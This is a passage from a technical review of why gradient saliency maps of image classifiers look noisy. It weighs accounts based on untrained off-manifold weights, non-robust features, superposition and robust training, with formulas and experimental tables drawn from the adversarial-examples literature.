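They assumed that all the data lie on a flat subspace, which leaves $\ell$ directions perpendicular to it. The weights $w_i$ start as random numbers with variance $1/d$, a standard choice. The output weights $u_i$ are set to $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$ at random, and training does not change them. Each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training images to the $w_i$. Those images have no component perpendicular to the subspace, so the perpendicular component of every $w_i$ stays at its random starting value.

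The gradient at an image $x_0$ is the sum of $u_i w_i$ over the $k$ hidden units that are active there. Melamed and her co-authors showed that, with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$, the part of this gradient that points off the subspace has a length of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

A companion theorem gives an upper limit of twice this length. If half the units are active and half the directions lie off the subspace, the length is between 0.35 and 0.71, regardless of the labels. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) applies this result to explanations and emphasises that off-manifold gradients deviate very little from their initial values. In a saliency map, that part of the gradient would show random numbers drawn before training.

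A large gradient does not guarantee that a small perturbation will change the answer, so Melamed and colleagues proved separately that such a perturbation exists. They constructed a single direction off the subspace that can flip the answer for any image in the subspace, with only the sign and size of the step depending on the image. The proof requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$, which severely limits the network's width. It allows at most three hidden units for images the size of MNIST digits, and about 200 for a photograph with 150,528 values. The group attributes this requirement to their proof method. They also note that their perturbation does not follow the gradient, because they could not control which units would switch on along the way. The theorem therefore shows that a small step in the untrained directions can change the answer, but not that a step along the gradient shown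 in the saliency map would do so.

Their experiments go beyond what they could prove. They projected MNIST digits onto a 32-dimensional subspace, trained three-layer networks on them, and used PGD to attack 200 images. In networks where they had scaled down the first layer's initial weights, attacks needed larger perturbations, both when restricted to directions off the subspace and when free to move in any direction. Attacks confined to the subspace needed perturbations of almost the same size as before. This is what one would expect if leftover random weights cause the vulnerability.

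The theory also suggests L2 regularisation, which many people already use, as a remedy. It shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, and after $T$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ and strength $\lambda$ it has multiplied the leftover weights by $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, 50,000 steps would reduce them to about 8% of their starting size. A saliency map of a network trained this way may therefore contain much less leftover noise.

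Real images also fit the assumption only roughly. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variance, but images vary a little in the others, so training can change the weights there. Melamed and colleagues state that whether the result holds for curved manifolds is an open problem. A map made mostly of noise from the starting weights would also not have located objects as well as Simonyan and colleagues' map did.

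### A boundary close to the images

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, had already proposed a similar account of deep networks and curved manifolds, based on experiments and informal argument. Early in training, the boundary between two classes moves very close to the image manifold. It then bends into shallow dimples to pass on the correct side of each training image. The dimples can be shallow if the network's confidence changes steeply perpendicular to the manifold, so training favours large gradients in that direction. An attacker then needs only a short perpendicular step to cross the boundary.

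This would explain why a perturbation that changes a classifier's label from "cat" to "guacamole" does not make the image look like guacamole. The perturbation is roughly perpendicular to the direction in which real pictures of guacamole lie. A typical perpendicular unit vector has positive and negative entries of size about $1/\sqrt{n}$ across all $n$ pixel values, so it looks like random noise. On this account, the scattered bright pixels of a saliency map are the same noise.

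Adversarial examples that stay on the manifold are a difficulty for this account. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites them as a reason why leaving the manifold cannot be the full explanation. Shamir and colleagues knew of such examples, and mention the claim that these are ordinary errors of generalisation. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found across many image datasets and architectures that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the number of inputs grows. That fits the off-manifold account, but they leave open whether the cause is geometry and the distribution of the data, or the architecture of the networks.

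### Gradients that resemble white noise

Depth is a separate reason to distrust the gradient, wherever the data lie. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) studied networks with one input, one output, 200 units in each hidden layer and random, untrained weights. The derivative was computed at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, it resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, and the derivative at one input did not help predict the derivative at the next.

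They explained this by counting paths. The gradient is a sum over the paths from input to output on which every unit is active. Suppose each input activates half the units in each layer, and two inputs have a quarter of the units active in common. Then a unit active for the first input has an even chance of being active for the second. A path through $L$ layers contributes to both gradients only if all its units are active for both inputs, so the correlation between the gradients is $1/2^L$. For 24 layers this is about one in 17 million.

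Many newer networks are residual networks, in which skip connections add the input of each block of layers to its output. This makes the decay much slower. Balduzzi and colleagues calculated a correlation of 0.7 for a suitably rescaled residual network with 100 layers. They confirmed the contrast on CIFAR-10 photographs, where the gradients kept their visible structure in a 50-layer residual network but not in a 50-layer plain one.

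This is weaker support for the artefact view than the phrase "white noise" suggests. The analysis describes networks before training, and the group expected the effect to weaken during training. The assumption about shared units is also more plausible for two unrelated photographs than for two nearly identical ones, which activate mostly the same units. If the gradient of a trained network changed completely between neighbouring images, a single FGSM step would rarely work, but Goodfellow and colleagues found that it often does.

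### A term that affects the map and not the answer

The argument by Srinivas and Fleuret about adding the same function $h(x)$ to every logit supports the artefact view in a different way, because it needs no assumption about manifolds, depth or training. The extra term $\nabla_x h$ appears in every logit map but cancels in the loss gradient:

$$\sum_k \left(p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=y]\right)\left(\nabla_x z_k + \nabla_x h\right) = \nabla_x L + \nabla_x h \underbrace{\sum_k \left(p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=y]\right)}_{=\,1-1\,=\,0} = \nabla_x L$$

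So this objection applies to maps of single logits, and an attacker who follows the loss gradient can ignore it.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, applied the trick to VGG19, an ImageNet network. They used Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap by weighting the activations of a late layer according to the gradient of a class score. They increased every logit by ten times the total activation at the top left position of the last pooling layer. The network's probabilities did not change, and neither did the heatmaps computed from them. But the heatmaps computed from logits now highlighted the top left corner, whether the class was a football, a maze or a dog.

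Further training would not remove the added term from the altered network, because the derivative of the loss with respect to that term is zero. Lerma and Lucas conclude that something similar could arise by accident. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) describes the same weakness in class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM. Adding the same constant to one feature's weights for every class makes the feature brighter in the heatmap without changing the probabilities.

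### Logits as a model of what images look like

If the logit gradient could be anything, why do the maps of ordinary networks show objects at all? Srinivas and Fleuret proposed treating the exponential of a logit, $e^{z_c(x)}$, as proportional to the probability density of images of class $c$, which measures how typical $x$ is of, say, gazelle pictures. Softmax then follows from Bayes' rule if all classes are equally common, and $\nabla_x z_c$ shows how to make the image more typical of class $c$. They conjectured that maps look sensible when this implicit density resembles the real one, which classifier training does not require.

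To test this, they trained four versions of an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first was an ordinary network. The second used score matching, which pulls the gradient of the logit towards the gradient of the real log-density. The third used a term designed to do the opposite, and the fourth penalised the size of the logit gradient. As one measure of the implicit density, they synthesised images of each class by following the logit gradient uphill from random inputs, then checked how often a separately trained classifier recognised the class.

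| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Synthesised images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Penalty on gradient size | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The saliency maps followed the same pattern. Maps from the score-matched and penalised networks showed recognisable structure, and those from the anti-score-matched network were the noisiest. When Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the pixels that each map ranked lowest with the image's average value, the score-matched and penalised networks kept the most accuracy and the anti-score-matched network kept the least.

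They repeated this test using one ordinary network to evaluate all four sets of maps. The maps from the score-matched and penalised networks were better than the ordinary network's own maps at identifying pixels it could do without. This counts against the view that a network's gradient is the best guide to what that network uses. But the result may only reflect that clean maps tend to outline the object, and any decent classifier can do without some of the background. The test also relies on altered images, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls a model's behaviour on images far from the manifold "extrapolation, not interpretation".

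The experiments show that one can change the quality of the maps a great deal while accuracy changes by a few percentage points. They give weaker evidence that density is the cause. The simple penalty, which was not designed to model densities, gave a higher recognition score than score matching, and Srinivas and Fleuret could not explain why. The score also depended heavily on the settings, ranging from 41% to 86% among score-matched networks with an accuracy above 70%. The ordinary network assigned higher densities to noisy images than to real ones, so its implicit density was poor in at least that respect.

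Even a perfect density model might give poor explanations. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) points out that the density of images falls very quickly away from the manifold, and that this fall can dominate the gradient. A map of such a logit would then mostly show how to make the picture look more like a photograph, whatever its subject. If the fall depends only on the distance from the manifold, dividing the density of gazelle pictures by the density of all pictures cancels it. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of that ratio has the same gradient as the log-probability of "gazelle", and this gradient is the loss gradient with its sign reversed.

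### Maps that compare classes

Defenders of gradient maps can accept the argument about $h(x)$ and compute maps from probabilities or differences between logits instead of individual logits, since $h$ cancels in both. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* generally favours probabilities, because the loss that trains the network is a function of them. It also warns that the gradients of probabilities tend to vanish when the network is very confident, and it includes a case for still using logits with Grad-CAM and similar methods.

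One can avoid the vanishing by rescaling. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated experiments on a map proposed by Wang and Wang in 2022, which for a class $t$ is

$$\nabla_x z_t - \sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s \nabla_x z_s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1-p_t}$$

This is the probability's gradient divided by $p_t(1-p_t)$, so it shows the same picture without fading. Because the weights $\alpha_s$ add up to 1, $h$ cancels here too.

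Their results suggest that the common part of the logits matters in ordinary networks, which the proof alone could not establish. They took nine networks trained on ImageNet and changed each pixel by up to 0.003, in small steps along the signs of a map. Following the logit map raised the logit, but only the comparative maps raised the probability and the accuracy. A large part of the ordinary logit gradient seems to raise the rival classes' logits too.

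Eriksson and colleagues also looked at bird photographs for which a network gave substantial probability to two species. The Grad-CAM heatmaps from the two logits looked much alike, while those from the two probabilities were almost complementary. When they kept only the regions that favoured the second species and blurred the rest, that species' share of the two probabilities rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with the logit heatmap and to 0.759 with the probability heatmap. This is good evidence that comparative maps explain better than logit maps why the network chose one class over another.

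Srinivas and Fleuret make a further argument that does apply to the loss gradient. Adding a very fine ripple of height $\epsilon$ and frequency $m$ to the loss changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$ but can change each derivative by up to $m\epsilon$. A ripple of height 0.001 and frequency 10,000 could change a derivative by 10. Two networks with almost identical losses can therefore have very different loss gradients. However, an attacker gains almost nothing by following such a ripple, so when a step along the gradient does change the label, the gradient reflects more than a ripple.

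Comparing classes does not answer the objection about the manifold. If the two-pixel network had the logits $f/2$ and $-f/2$, their difference would be $f$, and its gradient would still be $(1, 10)$. Removing the misleading entry requires changing the network so that it responds less to steps off the manifold. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) proves that this property is equivalent to having gradients that lie along the manifold.

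The two-pixel example, however, assumes that the second pixel never varies. Suppose it were 0.02 brighter than mid-grey in every image with a positive label and 0.02 darker in all the others. Nobody looking at the images would notice, but the pixel would predict the label perfectly, and its brightness on the saliency map would mark real evidence. A change that people cannot see therefore does not necessarily lead off the manifold.

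## The view that the gradient truthfully shows features people cannot see

Training rewards a network for predicting labels, so the network can use any pattern in the images that helps. Some of these patterns may be too faint or intricate for people to notice. If a network relies on them, an accurate map of its sensitivities must include them, and will look like noise to a reader who expects recognizable parts such as horns and legs. On this view, the scattered bright pixels mark evidence that people don't recognize, and a tidier map would be less accurate. The view is right only if the faint patterns predict labels in unaltered photographs.

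### A second pixel that predicts the label

The network that computes $f(x) = x_1 + 10x_2$ had a large weight on a pixel that never varied. Now suppose that $x_1$ is 1 in images with a positive label and −1 in the others, and that $x_2$ is 0.1 and −0.1 in the same way. The gradient is still $(1, 10)$, so the saliency map is unchanged. But the second pixel alone is now enough to classify every image, and it contributes $10 \times 0.1 = 1$ to the score, as much as the first.

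When the second pixel was always mid-grey, the attack gave it a value that no image had, but here the attack gives it roughly the value it has in images of the other class. At the image $(1, 0.1)$ the score is 2, and the shortest perturbation that brings it to zero changes the first pixel by about −0.02 and the second by about −0.2, which takes the second pixel from 0.1 to about −0.1.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, analysed a noisier problem of this kind. Each class follows a normal distribution, with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The most accurate classifier outputs the sign of $x \cdot \Sigma^{-1}\mu$. If the pixels vary independently, the weight of pixel $i$ is $\mu_i/\sigma_i^2$, its mean divided by its variance. Suppose the first pixel has mean ±1 and standard deviation 1, and the second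 has mean ±0.1 and standard deviation 0.1. The weights are then $1/1 = 1$ and $0.1/0.01 = 10$, so $f$ is the best possible classifier for these data. It classifies 92% of images correctly, compared with 84% for the first pixel alone.

The gradient $(1, 10)$ can therefore come from a weight that training never changed or from the best possible use of the data, and the map alone does not show which.

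### Useful features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues call any function that turns an image into a number a feature, once they have shifted and scaled it to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. How furry an image is would be one example. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature $f$ is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

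It is robust if some of the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but an attacker can make its correlation with the label negative. In the noise-free two-pixel example, the second pixel divided by 0.1 is a feature with a correlation of 1. An attacker with a budget of 0.2 can lower this to $1 - 0.2/0.1 = -1$. The first pixel still has a correlation of 0.8 under the same budget.

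For a linear feature $f(x) = a \cdot x$, the robust correlation has a simple form, which Goh (2019) derives in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] - \varepsilon\,\|a\|_*$$

Here $a$ is the feature's input gradient, and the norm $\|a\|_*$ determines how much the worst-case step can increase the feature (L1 for an L-infinity budget, L2 for an L2 budget). Of two equally useful linear features, the one with the larger gradient is therefore less robust. It also contributes more to the saliency map if the network gives both features the same weight. So if standard networks use non-robust features at all, these features should dominate the map.

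### Training on images that look mislabelled

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a standard network on CIFAR-10. They then used PGD to perturb each training image towards a target class, with a perturbation of L2 norm at most 0.5, about the same as changing each of the image's 3,072 values by two brightness steps. They labelled each perturbed image with its target class, so a cat that the network now classified as a deer went into a new training set as a deer, although a person would still see a cat. Finally, they trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on unperturbed test photographs with the correct labels.

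They ran the experiment in two versions. In one, they drew the target class at random for each image. In the other, every class had a fixed target, such as deer for all cats and frog for all dogs. They repeated both on Restricted ImageNet, a collection of nine broad animal groups.

| Training set | Clean CIFAR-10 images | Clean Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
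| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. (The other column is harder to judge, because 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories in Restricted ImageNet are dogs.)

With random labels, cats carry all ten labels about equally often, so the new network has little to learn from except the perturbations. With fixed labels, a network that learned to recognise cats by their visible content would call them deer, and would get every clean cat wrong. The fixed version therefore also tests whether training picks up faint patterns when there are obvious ones to learn instead. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with fixed labels gave clean images their correct label 43.7% of the time, and the shifted label that had been paired with their visible content in training only 16.2% of the time.

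This experiment can distinguish the two cases that the gradient could not. Perturbing the image $(1, 0.1)$ with a budget of 0.2 changes it to roughly $(0.98, -0.1)$, which is given a negative label. If the second pixel predicts the label in clean images, a new network that learns to use it will classify those images correctly. If the second pixel is always zero in clean images, it can't help classify them, and the first pixel is now paired with the wrong label in training, so the new network should fail.

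As a check, Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations from a robust network instead. Such small perturbations rarely change a robust network's prediction, so they should contain little for another network to learn. The new networks scored 25.2% with random labels and 5.8% with fixed ones. In the fixed version, they predicted the shifted label 65.5% of the time because they had learned the visible content.

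Predictive patterns in the data would also explain Szegedy and colleagues' finding that attacks carry over from one network to another, because networks trained on similar photographs would pick up many of the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-label images, and attacks on the original network most often fooled the architectures that had learned the most.

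"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" concludes that as long as networks rely on non-robust features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. It argues against methods that force explanations to look sensible, because these hide features that the network uses. Averaging the map over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, may have this effect, but the paper did not test any saliency maps. Its evidence comes from PGD perturbations, each built from many gradients. It shows that these perturbations contain predictive patterns, but not how much of a single gradient consists of them.

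*Natural Jammers* (2026) gives another reason for the map to show these features. It identifies unperturbed test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and it attributes the difference to non-robust features that mislead the standard networks. If this is correct, a map that left out the non-robust features would hide the cause of some errors on unperturbed images.

### Leaks and copies

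In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several comments on the paper, with replies. One was about the random labels, which do not quite prevent a network from learning from the visible content. In the two-pixel example, a perturbation towards the positive class raises the first pixel by 0.02, whether it started at 1 or at −1. On average the first pixel is therefore slightly higher in images labelled positive, and a network could learn the correct rule from that difference.

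Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leakage on CIFAR-10. He took ten linear features that provably resist small perturbations, trained a linear classifier on them alone, and tested it on clean images. With random labels it scored 23.5%, well above chance. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that figure matches the result for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so the leak is a larger share than his comparison suggests, and nonlinear features might reveal more of it. With fixed labels the classifier scored 6.81%, below chance, so Goh found no leak there and accepted that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy.

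The fixed-label result is therefore more reliable. Later work such as *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeats the experiment on medical images with randomly chosen targets. To a radiologist, the training images would look unchanged but mislabelled. If a network trained on them does better than chance, part of its score may still come from leaked visible features.

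Eric Wallace suggested instead that the new network may simply be learning to copy the original, since its training labels are the original network's predictions for the perturbed images. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that the result holds across architectures, so the new network cannot be copying the original's weights. They said that copying the features is what they claim happens, and that the copy would generalise only if those features did.

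That last step does not always hold. In the original two-pixel example, where the second pixel never varies, $x_1 + 10x_2$ fits every relabelled image, and a perfect copy of it would also get every clean image right because of the first pixel alone. The stronger part of the reply is that a few labelled points determine a linear model, whereas a deep network is so flexible that the labels of a whole training set need not determine it. An accidental perfect copy is then unlikely, although a partial one is harder to rule out.

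### Perturbations that contain no features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that fool one network and teach other networks nothing. He attacked a network $f$ while keeping ten others, trained on the same data from different starting weights, on the correct answer. Each step reduced

$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

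The first term pulls $f$ towards the target class $t$, and the second keeps the other networks on the correct class $y$. Under an L-infinity budget of 8/255, these perturbations fooled $f$ 98.6% of the time. A newly trained network that was not used to construct them gave the target class for only 0.8% of them, compared with 52.1% of ordinary PGD perturbations.

Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-label experiment on CIFAR-10 with both kinds of perturbation.

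| Perturbations in the training set | Clean images given the correct label | Clean images given the shifted label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, L-infinity budget | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity budget | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary PGD, L2 budget | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 budget | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With Nakkiran's perturbations, the new network learned the visible content and almost never gave the correct label. A standard network's gradient must therefore contain directions that change the network's prediction but are unrelated to what the classes look like. Nakkiran pictures the gradient as the sum of two components, one along the data manifold that carries features and a random one that leads off the manifold. PGD follows both components, and a saliency map shows their sum without indicating which bright pixels come from which component.

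Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant only that some adversarial examples come from features, so fixing every bug in a network would still leave it vulnerable. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adopts the same division and calls the examples that do not use such features "adversarial bugs". Engstrom and colleagues also argued that networks in the fixed-label experiment rely more on the faint patterns than on the visible ones. This holds for their own results and for Nakkiran's under the L2 budget, but ordinary PGD gave the opposite result under the L-infinity budget, so which patterns a network relies on more seems to depend on how the perturbations are made.

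Nakkiran's second example, which needs no attack on a group of networks, uses images that are each entirely black or entirely white, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. With black as −1 and white as 1, a simple linear classifier can withstand an L-infinity perturbation of 0.9. Nakkiran trained an 18-layer residual network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its classification of almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, so its steep gradient came from memorising the wrong labels. The black and white squares have no hidden feature for a saliency map of this network to show.

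He also considers the definition of a non-robust feature empty, because every dataset has such features. In the original two-pixel example, $x_1 + 10x_2$ agrees with $x_1$ on every image, so it is perfectly useful, but changing the second pixel by just over 0.1 reverses it. It therefore counts as a useful, non-robust feature even though everything predictive about it is robust. Goh noticed the same flaw, that a mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless non-robust one fits the definition. Engstrom and colleagues concede this but argue that the fixed-label experiment excludes such mixtures, because an attack would reverse only the useless part, and a network trained on the result would learn the useful part with the wrong label. The experiment is thus better evidence for hidden predictors than the definition is.

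### Do the features help other kinds of network?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) accept that the faint patterns help a classifier but doubt that this makes them real features, since a meaningless mark added to every picture of a class would also help. They argue that a real feature should also be useful to networks that learn in other ways. They compared training on labels with three methods that learn from images alone: contrastive learning, which trains a network to match altered copies of the same image; masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden patches; and diffusion, which trains it to remove noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's outputs and tested it on clean images.

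Their training images came from a different method, also by Ilyas and colleagues. It starts with a randomly chosen photograph and adjusts it until the last hidden layer of a standard network responds to it as it does to some other training image. The adjusted photograph gets that other image's label but still looks much like the original photograph. Ilyas and colleagues had trained on such images and labels and reached 87.7% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. Using a robust network instead of a standard one produces images that contain mostly robust features.

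Li and colleagues divided each method's accuracy by its accuracy on the original images. The lowest ratio among the four methods on CIFAR-10 was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the lowest ratios were 0.134 and 0.672. Attacks also carried over poorly between methods. An attack on the contrastive objective lowered a classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 78.51% to 70.31%, while an attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.78%. The gap was smaller for a simplified version of the contrastive attack, which lowered accuracy to 33.20%.

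The low scores may arise because a method that uses no labels during its main training learns what the images mostly contain, which here is a randomly chosen photograph unrelated to the label. Such a method could easily miss a faint pattern, even one that predicts the label well. Each method also seems to have its own faint patterns. Li and colleagues made non-robust images from the self-supervised networks too, and each method learned best from the images made with its own kind of network. On images made from a contrastive network, networks trained by contrastive learning reached 60.02%, while supervised networks reached 18.71%.

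This weakens the idea that hidden features are a stable part of what a cat looks like. It weakens the claim about saliency maps much less, because the map of a classifier trained on labels should show whatever that classifier uses, including shortcuts that no other kind of network would take.

### Features that share directions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause inside the network. A layer with $n$ units has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions. If most features are absent from most images, the network can store many more than $n$ of them by letting their directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. Suppose the layer's output is $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction, a vector of length 1. Reading off the strength of feature $t$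 then gives

$$v_t \cdot h = a_t + \sum_{i \neq t} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_t)$$

The sum is interference from other features. On an ordinary image, few of these features are active, so the interference is small and the network can suppress it. An attacker can activate many at once. If 100 features each overlap with feature $t$ by 0.1, activating each at a strength of 0.1 adds $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1$, as much as feature $t$ itself adds at full strength. Goodfellow and colleagues made the same argument about many small contributions from pixels instead of features.

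Gorton and Lewis tested this in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was present. The number of features stored per dimension correlated almost perfectly with vulnerability to a type of attack used in earlier work on superposition ($r \approx 0.99$). Vulnerability to a gradient attack also rose, apart from a dip where features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, the network with standard training had about twice the average interference of the adversarially trained one.

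Researchers can't set the amount of superposition in a real image classifier, so the evidence there is less direct. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that describe a layer's output as a sum of a few features from a long list. The autoencoders described adversarially trained ImageNet networks more accurately than standard ones, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. PGD also raised the average number of active features in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351, while FGSM raised it only to 128.

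The autoencoder result has another possible explanation. If adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues would expect, the network has fewer features left, and an autoencoder should describe them more easily whatever their directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also warns that untested confounds limit what this measure reveals about interference. Experiments on toy models and vision transformers in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) show that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but leave open whether it is necessary.

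Gorton and Lewis explain the relabelling experiment differently. They propose that perturbations teach a new network something because they contain interfering combinations of useful features. Their explanation would change how gradients should be interpreted. The derivative of $v_t \cdot h$ with respect to the strength of feature $i$ is the overlap $v_i \cdot v_t$. In the example above, this is 1 for feature $t$ and 0.1 for each of the 100 others. Together, the others have a length of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.1^2} = 1$, so interference makes up as much of this gradient as the feature itself.

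Such a network's saliency map for "gazelle" would be accurate, because the network does respond to all of these patterns. But some of the bright pixels might come from a feature that detects wheel spokes and shares part of its direction with one that detects horns. The wheel feature helps the network recognise bicycles, and those pixels are not evidence that spokes are related to gazelles.

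## The view that robust training makes the gradient readable

The scattered bright pixels on a saliency map may come from leftover random weights or from faint patterns that predict the label. Either would make the network easy to fool, so people who study adversarial training have less need to decide between them. They think the problem is with standard networks, and that people can read the gradient of a network trained to withstand small perturbations.

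If a network's label stays the same under every change too small to notice, then any step along the gradient that does change the label is large enough to see, and the map marks pixels whose visible change would affect the label. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe this in terms of invariance. People ignore small changes to the pixels, so a network trained to be unaffected by them should be closer to human vision.

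In the two-pixel example with images $(1, 0.1)$ and $(-1, -0.1)$, a perturbation of length 0.2 fools the network $x_1 + 10x_2$. The linear classifier that withstands the largest L2 perturbation on these images is $x_1 + 0.1x_2$, and fooling it takes a perturbation of length 1.005. In its saliency map, the first pixel is ten times as bright as the second, the reverse of the other network's map.

However, the argument proves only that the change must be visible, not that it must be meaningful. Heavy noise, for example, is easy to see but does not make a gazelle look like an ostrich. Only experiments can show whether a robust network's gradient points towards something people recognise.

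### What a robust network gives up

Tsipras and colleagues began with a mathematical example in which making a classifier robust lowers its accuracy. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the label ($1$ or $-1$) with probability $p$, and $d$ weak ones, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta$ times the label and standard deviation 1. With $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.04$, a single weak feature has the correct sign only about 52% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct more than 99.99% of the time.

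An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.08 can shift every weak feature to the mean it would have under the opposite label. The average is then almost always wrong. Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can escape this. If its error on clean inputs is $\delta$, its accuracy under an attack with a budget of at least $2\eta$ is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is right on 99% of clean inputs is right on at most 19% of attacked ones. Adversarial training of a linear classifier (a support vector machine) provably gives 95% accuracy, with or without an attack, for any budget below 1.

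The saliency map of the averaging classifier would show 10,000 equally bright pixels and one black one. A classifier that relied on the strong feature alone would have a map with a single bright pixel. That map is much easier to read because the classifier no longer uses most of the evidence. Someone choosing a network for a hospital may accept the loss of accuracy in return for a readable map. But a robust network's map doesn't help explain a decision that a standard network has already made, because it describes a different classifier.

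### Penalising the gradient

The earliest of the main experiments did not rely on adversarial training. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, revived a method from 1992 called double backpropagation, which adds the squared length of the input gradient to the training loss:

$$L(x, y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(x, y)\|_2^2$$

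An attacker with a small L2 budget $\varepsilon$ can increase the loss by about $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_2$, so penalising the size of the gradient directly limits the attack. The experiments used small convolutional networks trained on MNIST, photographs of house numbers and a set of printed letters. The penalised networks resisted perturbations computed on other networks well. Perturbations computed on the penalised networks themselves still fooled them, and the resulting images also fooled all the other networks.

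Many of these images looked like the digit the attacker was aiming for. If an attack turns a 0 into a convincing 6, a network that answers "6" has hardly made an error. Ross and Doshi-Velez therefore showed 11 people 30 altered digits each, without the original labels, and asked for the most plausible and second most plausible answers. They altered the MNIST digits with Papernot and colleagues' saliency-map attack, and the house numbers with repeated gradient-sign steps towards a target digit. They counted a network's mistake as reasonable if the person named the target in either answer or could not recognise the image as any digit.

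| People's judgement | Standard network | Distilled network | Penalised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: target most plausible | 2.0% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| MNIST: mistake reasonable | 26.0% | 23.5% | 41.8% |
| House numbers: target most plausible | 40.0% | 1.7% | 46.3% |
| House numbers: mistake reasonable | 63.3% | 25.4% | 81.5% |

(Distillation, an older defence, retrains a network on its own softened probabilities.)

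The penalised networks did best on every measure, but the evidence is weak. Their difference from the standard network in unreasonable mistakes had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08, so it could be due to chance. Mistakes on images that nobody could read also counted as reasonable, though they show little about whether the network relies on what people see.

Ross and Doshi-Velez compared the gradients by eye and did not have anyone in the study judge them. They found the penalised networks' gradients smoother and more sensible. The gradients of adversarially trained networks seemed only slightly better than a standard network's. They concluded that adversarial training works differently and does not make gradients readable. They also objected to methods such as SmoothGrad, because smoothing the map may hide a real sensitivity to background pixels, and they preferred to change the network itself.

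### Gradients and perturbations that look like objects

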